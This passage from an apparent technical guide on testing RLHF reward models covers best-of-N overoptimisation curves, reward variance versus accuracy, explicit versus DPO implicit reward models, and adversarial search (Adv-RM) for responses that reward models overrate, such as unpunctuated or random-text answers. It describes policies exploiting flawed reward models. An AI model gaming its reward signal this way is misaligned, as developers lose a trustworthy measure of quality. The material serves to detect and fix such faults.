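One set of 256 responses per prompt is enough to draw the whole curve. The developer sorts each prompt's responses by proxy score. The response in position i from the bottom has the highest proxy score in a random subset of N with probability C(i − 1, N − 1)/C(256, N), because the other N − 1 must all come from below it. Weighting the true scores by these probabilities gives the expected true score for each N. The developer then averages over prompts and plots the proxy and true scores against KL.

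If the true score levels off or falls while the proxy score keeps rising, the reward model is overrating some of the responses it selects. To compare two reward models, the developer should look at the true scores of the responses each one selects at the same N, since their proxy scores may be on different scales.

Best-of-N will miss faults that are very rare in the policy's responses. For example, reinforcement learning raised the overrated response from one in 10,000 samples to 69 per cent of the output, but a set of 64 samples would contain it only 0.6 per cent of the time. The trained policy is about 5.7 nats from the original. Best-of-N would need more than 800 samples to move that far, and even then only about 8 per cent of the sets would contain the response. A full test should therefore include a short reinforcement-learning run for each reward model, with true scores at several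 checkpoints.

### Why accuracy is not enough

A reward model's accuracy depends only on which response it scores higher. A policy also learns from how far apart the scores are, because reinforcement learning raises the probability of responses that score above the policy's average. If all its responses score nearly the same, the policy learns little.

Razin, Wang and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the variance of the reward model's scores over the policy's responses to one prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled responses. They prove that the time a policy needs to gain a given amount of reward is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of this variance. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times as long. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small training steps.

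The researchers put all the reward models on a common scale because multiplying every score by ten would raise the variance without adding information. A reward model can still have low variance on the policy's own responses if its scores differ mainly among responses the policy rarely writes. In their five-model experiment, the variance was 0.63 with only on-policy pairs, 0.56 with the even mixture, and 0.31 with only outside pairs. Similarly, a reward model trained on a pool with many terrible responses may learn to separate terrible responses from acceptable ones while giving the policy's own responses similar scores.

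They also built a sixth reward model by compressing the true reward's scores without changing their order. It was perfectly accurate, but its variance was only 0.11, and it improved the policy more slowly than the less accurate models did. Across the six models, the gain in true reward after one pass through the prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. A combination of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These results come from only six models, and including one designed to be accurate but slow helped make the correlation with accuracy negative.

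High variance can also be harmful. Another experiment compared four public reward models. One had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest increase in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and true reward did not rise as much. Which of the four worked best also depended on the policy, which may partly explain why Malik and colleagues' Llama-based reward models did so badly.

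A developer should therefore report variance on the policy's own responses alongside accuracy. For prompts with several good answers, most of the variance should lie between good and bad responses. Ties is designed to detect variance among equally good responses, which pushes the policy towards a single answer.

### Why results from DPO do not settle the matter

Much of the evidence on varied responses, including the tests of diverse values and of multi-model pools, comes from policies trained with DPO. DPO turns the policy into an implicit reward model that scores a response y as β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), where π is the trained policy and π_ref is the model it started from. An ordinary, explicit reward model calculates its score from its internal activations for the whole response.

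In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of reward model on the same UltraFeedback pairs, starting from the same six language models. The table shows the reward models' average accuracy in per cent.

| Test responses | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
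| Maths and programming | 62.1 | 72.0 |

The same data therefore produced reward models with different strengths. Razin, Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the implicit model's reliance on particular tokens. Raising the probability of one phrase can lower the probability of another with the same meaning, because the two are alternatives for the same place in the response. In a small experiment, both kinds of model learned to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit ones were right only about 2 per cent of the time.

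This suggests that varied wording may matter more for DPO than for an explicit reward model, which can often recognise a paraphrase from its activations. No one has tested that prediction by varying the diversity of the pairs.

A model can also be good at judging responses without being able to write good ones. On a puzzle about finding a route through a network, implicit reward models distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3 per cent of the time but never wrote a valid route. A dataset that produces a weak DPO policy may therefore still contain what a reward model needs to judge responses well, and the developer has to train the reward model to find out.

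### Searching for responses the reward model misjudges

The tests so far use responses that someone collected or that ordinary optimisation happened to produce. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduces Adv-RM, which trains a second policy to find responses that the reward model overrates.

The adversarial policy earns a reward of

r₁(y) − λ · r₂(y)

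where r₁ is the reward model under attack, r₂ is another reward model, and λ is usually above 1. The formula applies only if r₁ scores the response above the original policy's average for the prompt. Otherwise the reward is much lower. Suppose that average is 0 and λ is 2. A response that scores 1.5 and 1.2 earns −0.9, and one that scores 1.0 and −2.0 earns 5.0. The adversary therefore looks for responses that r₁ likes and r₂ strongly dislikes.

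An attack counted as successful if r₁ scored the response above average while a gold reward model put it in roughly the bottom 2.5 per cent. Adv-RM succeeded on all 128 test prompts. Training an ordinary policy against r₁ for three times the best number of steps succeeded on about 1 per cent of them, so ordinary overoptimisation would have exposed almost none of these faults. Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three leading reward models, including Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron, and succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time. Those models gave high scores to responses with no punctuation and responses with random text in the middle.

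Bukharin and colleagues also use these responses as training data. They pair each successful attack with an above-average response from the original policy and label the attack as the rejected one. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the dataset, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack it again. After two rounds, the attacks stopped working, and policies could train for three times as many steps before they began to exploit the reward model.

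The attacks can supply bad responses that a generator trained for both quality and variety avoids. But no person or judge labels the new pairs. Instead, the method assumes that a response is bad if the two reward models disagree about it strongly enough. In the gold-model test, this was a fair assumption for the adversary's responses, where disagreement correlated with true quality at −0.70. For ordinary samples, the correlation was only −0.05.

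The assumption could fail for the responses that a more varied dataset is meant to add. Suppose r₁ gives high scores to good religious condolences, but r₂, trained on secular ones, scores them very low. The adversary could earn a high reward by writing good religious condolences, and the new pairs would then label them as losers. A judge or a person should check a sample of the attacks before they enter the dataset. The attacks are also likely to miss faults that both reward models share, because the adversary earns little for finding them.

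A developer who trains on these pairs also needs a different attack for the final test, with new prompts and a different second reward model. Otherwise the test may show only that the reward model has learned to resist one adversary.

### Signs of failure and their likely causes

Several causes can produce the same result, so the table also suggests a check for each.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to check |
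|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises on held-out pairs from the same sources but not on unseen models | The reward model recognises authors or traces of the generating prompt | How often each source wins, and whether a classifier can pick winners without the user's prompt |
| Accuracy falls after rewrites or a change of format | It relies on wording, length or layout | Pairs that differ only in those features |
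| Models trained with different seeds choose different responses | The pairs leave the reward model underspecified | Which kinds of difference few pairs contain |
| The proxy score rises with N while the true score falls | It overrates a kind of response that the pairs rarely contain | The highest-scoring responses with low true scores |
| Best-of-N works, but reinforcement learning barely improves the policy | Low reward variance, or a reward model from another lineage | Variance on the policy's own responses, and a second base model |
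| Equally good answers get very different scores | Few comparisons between good answers, or a biased judge | Ties, and the judge's labels on those comparisons |
| Variety helps with trusted labels but not with self-made ones | The judge shares the generator's errors | The judge's accuracy on the added kinds of response |
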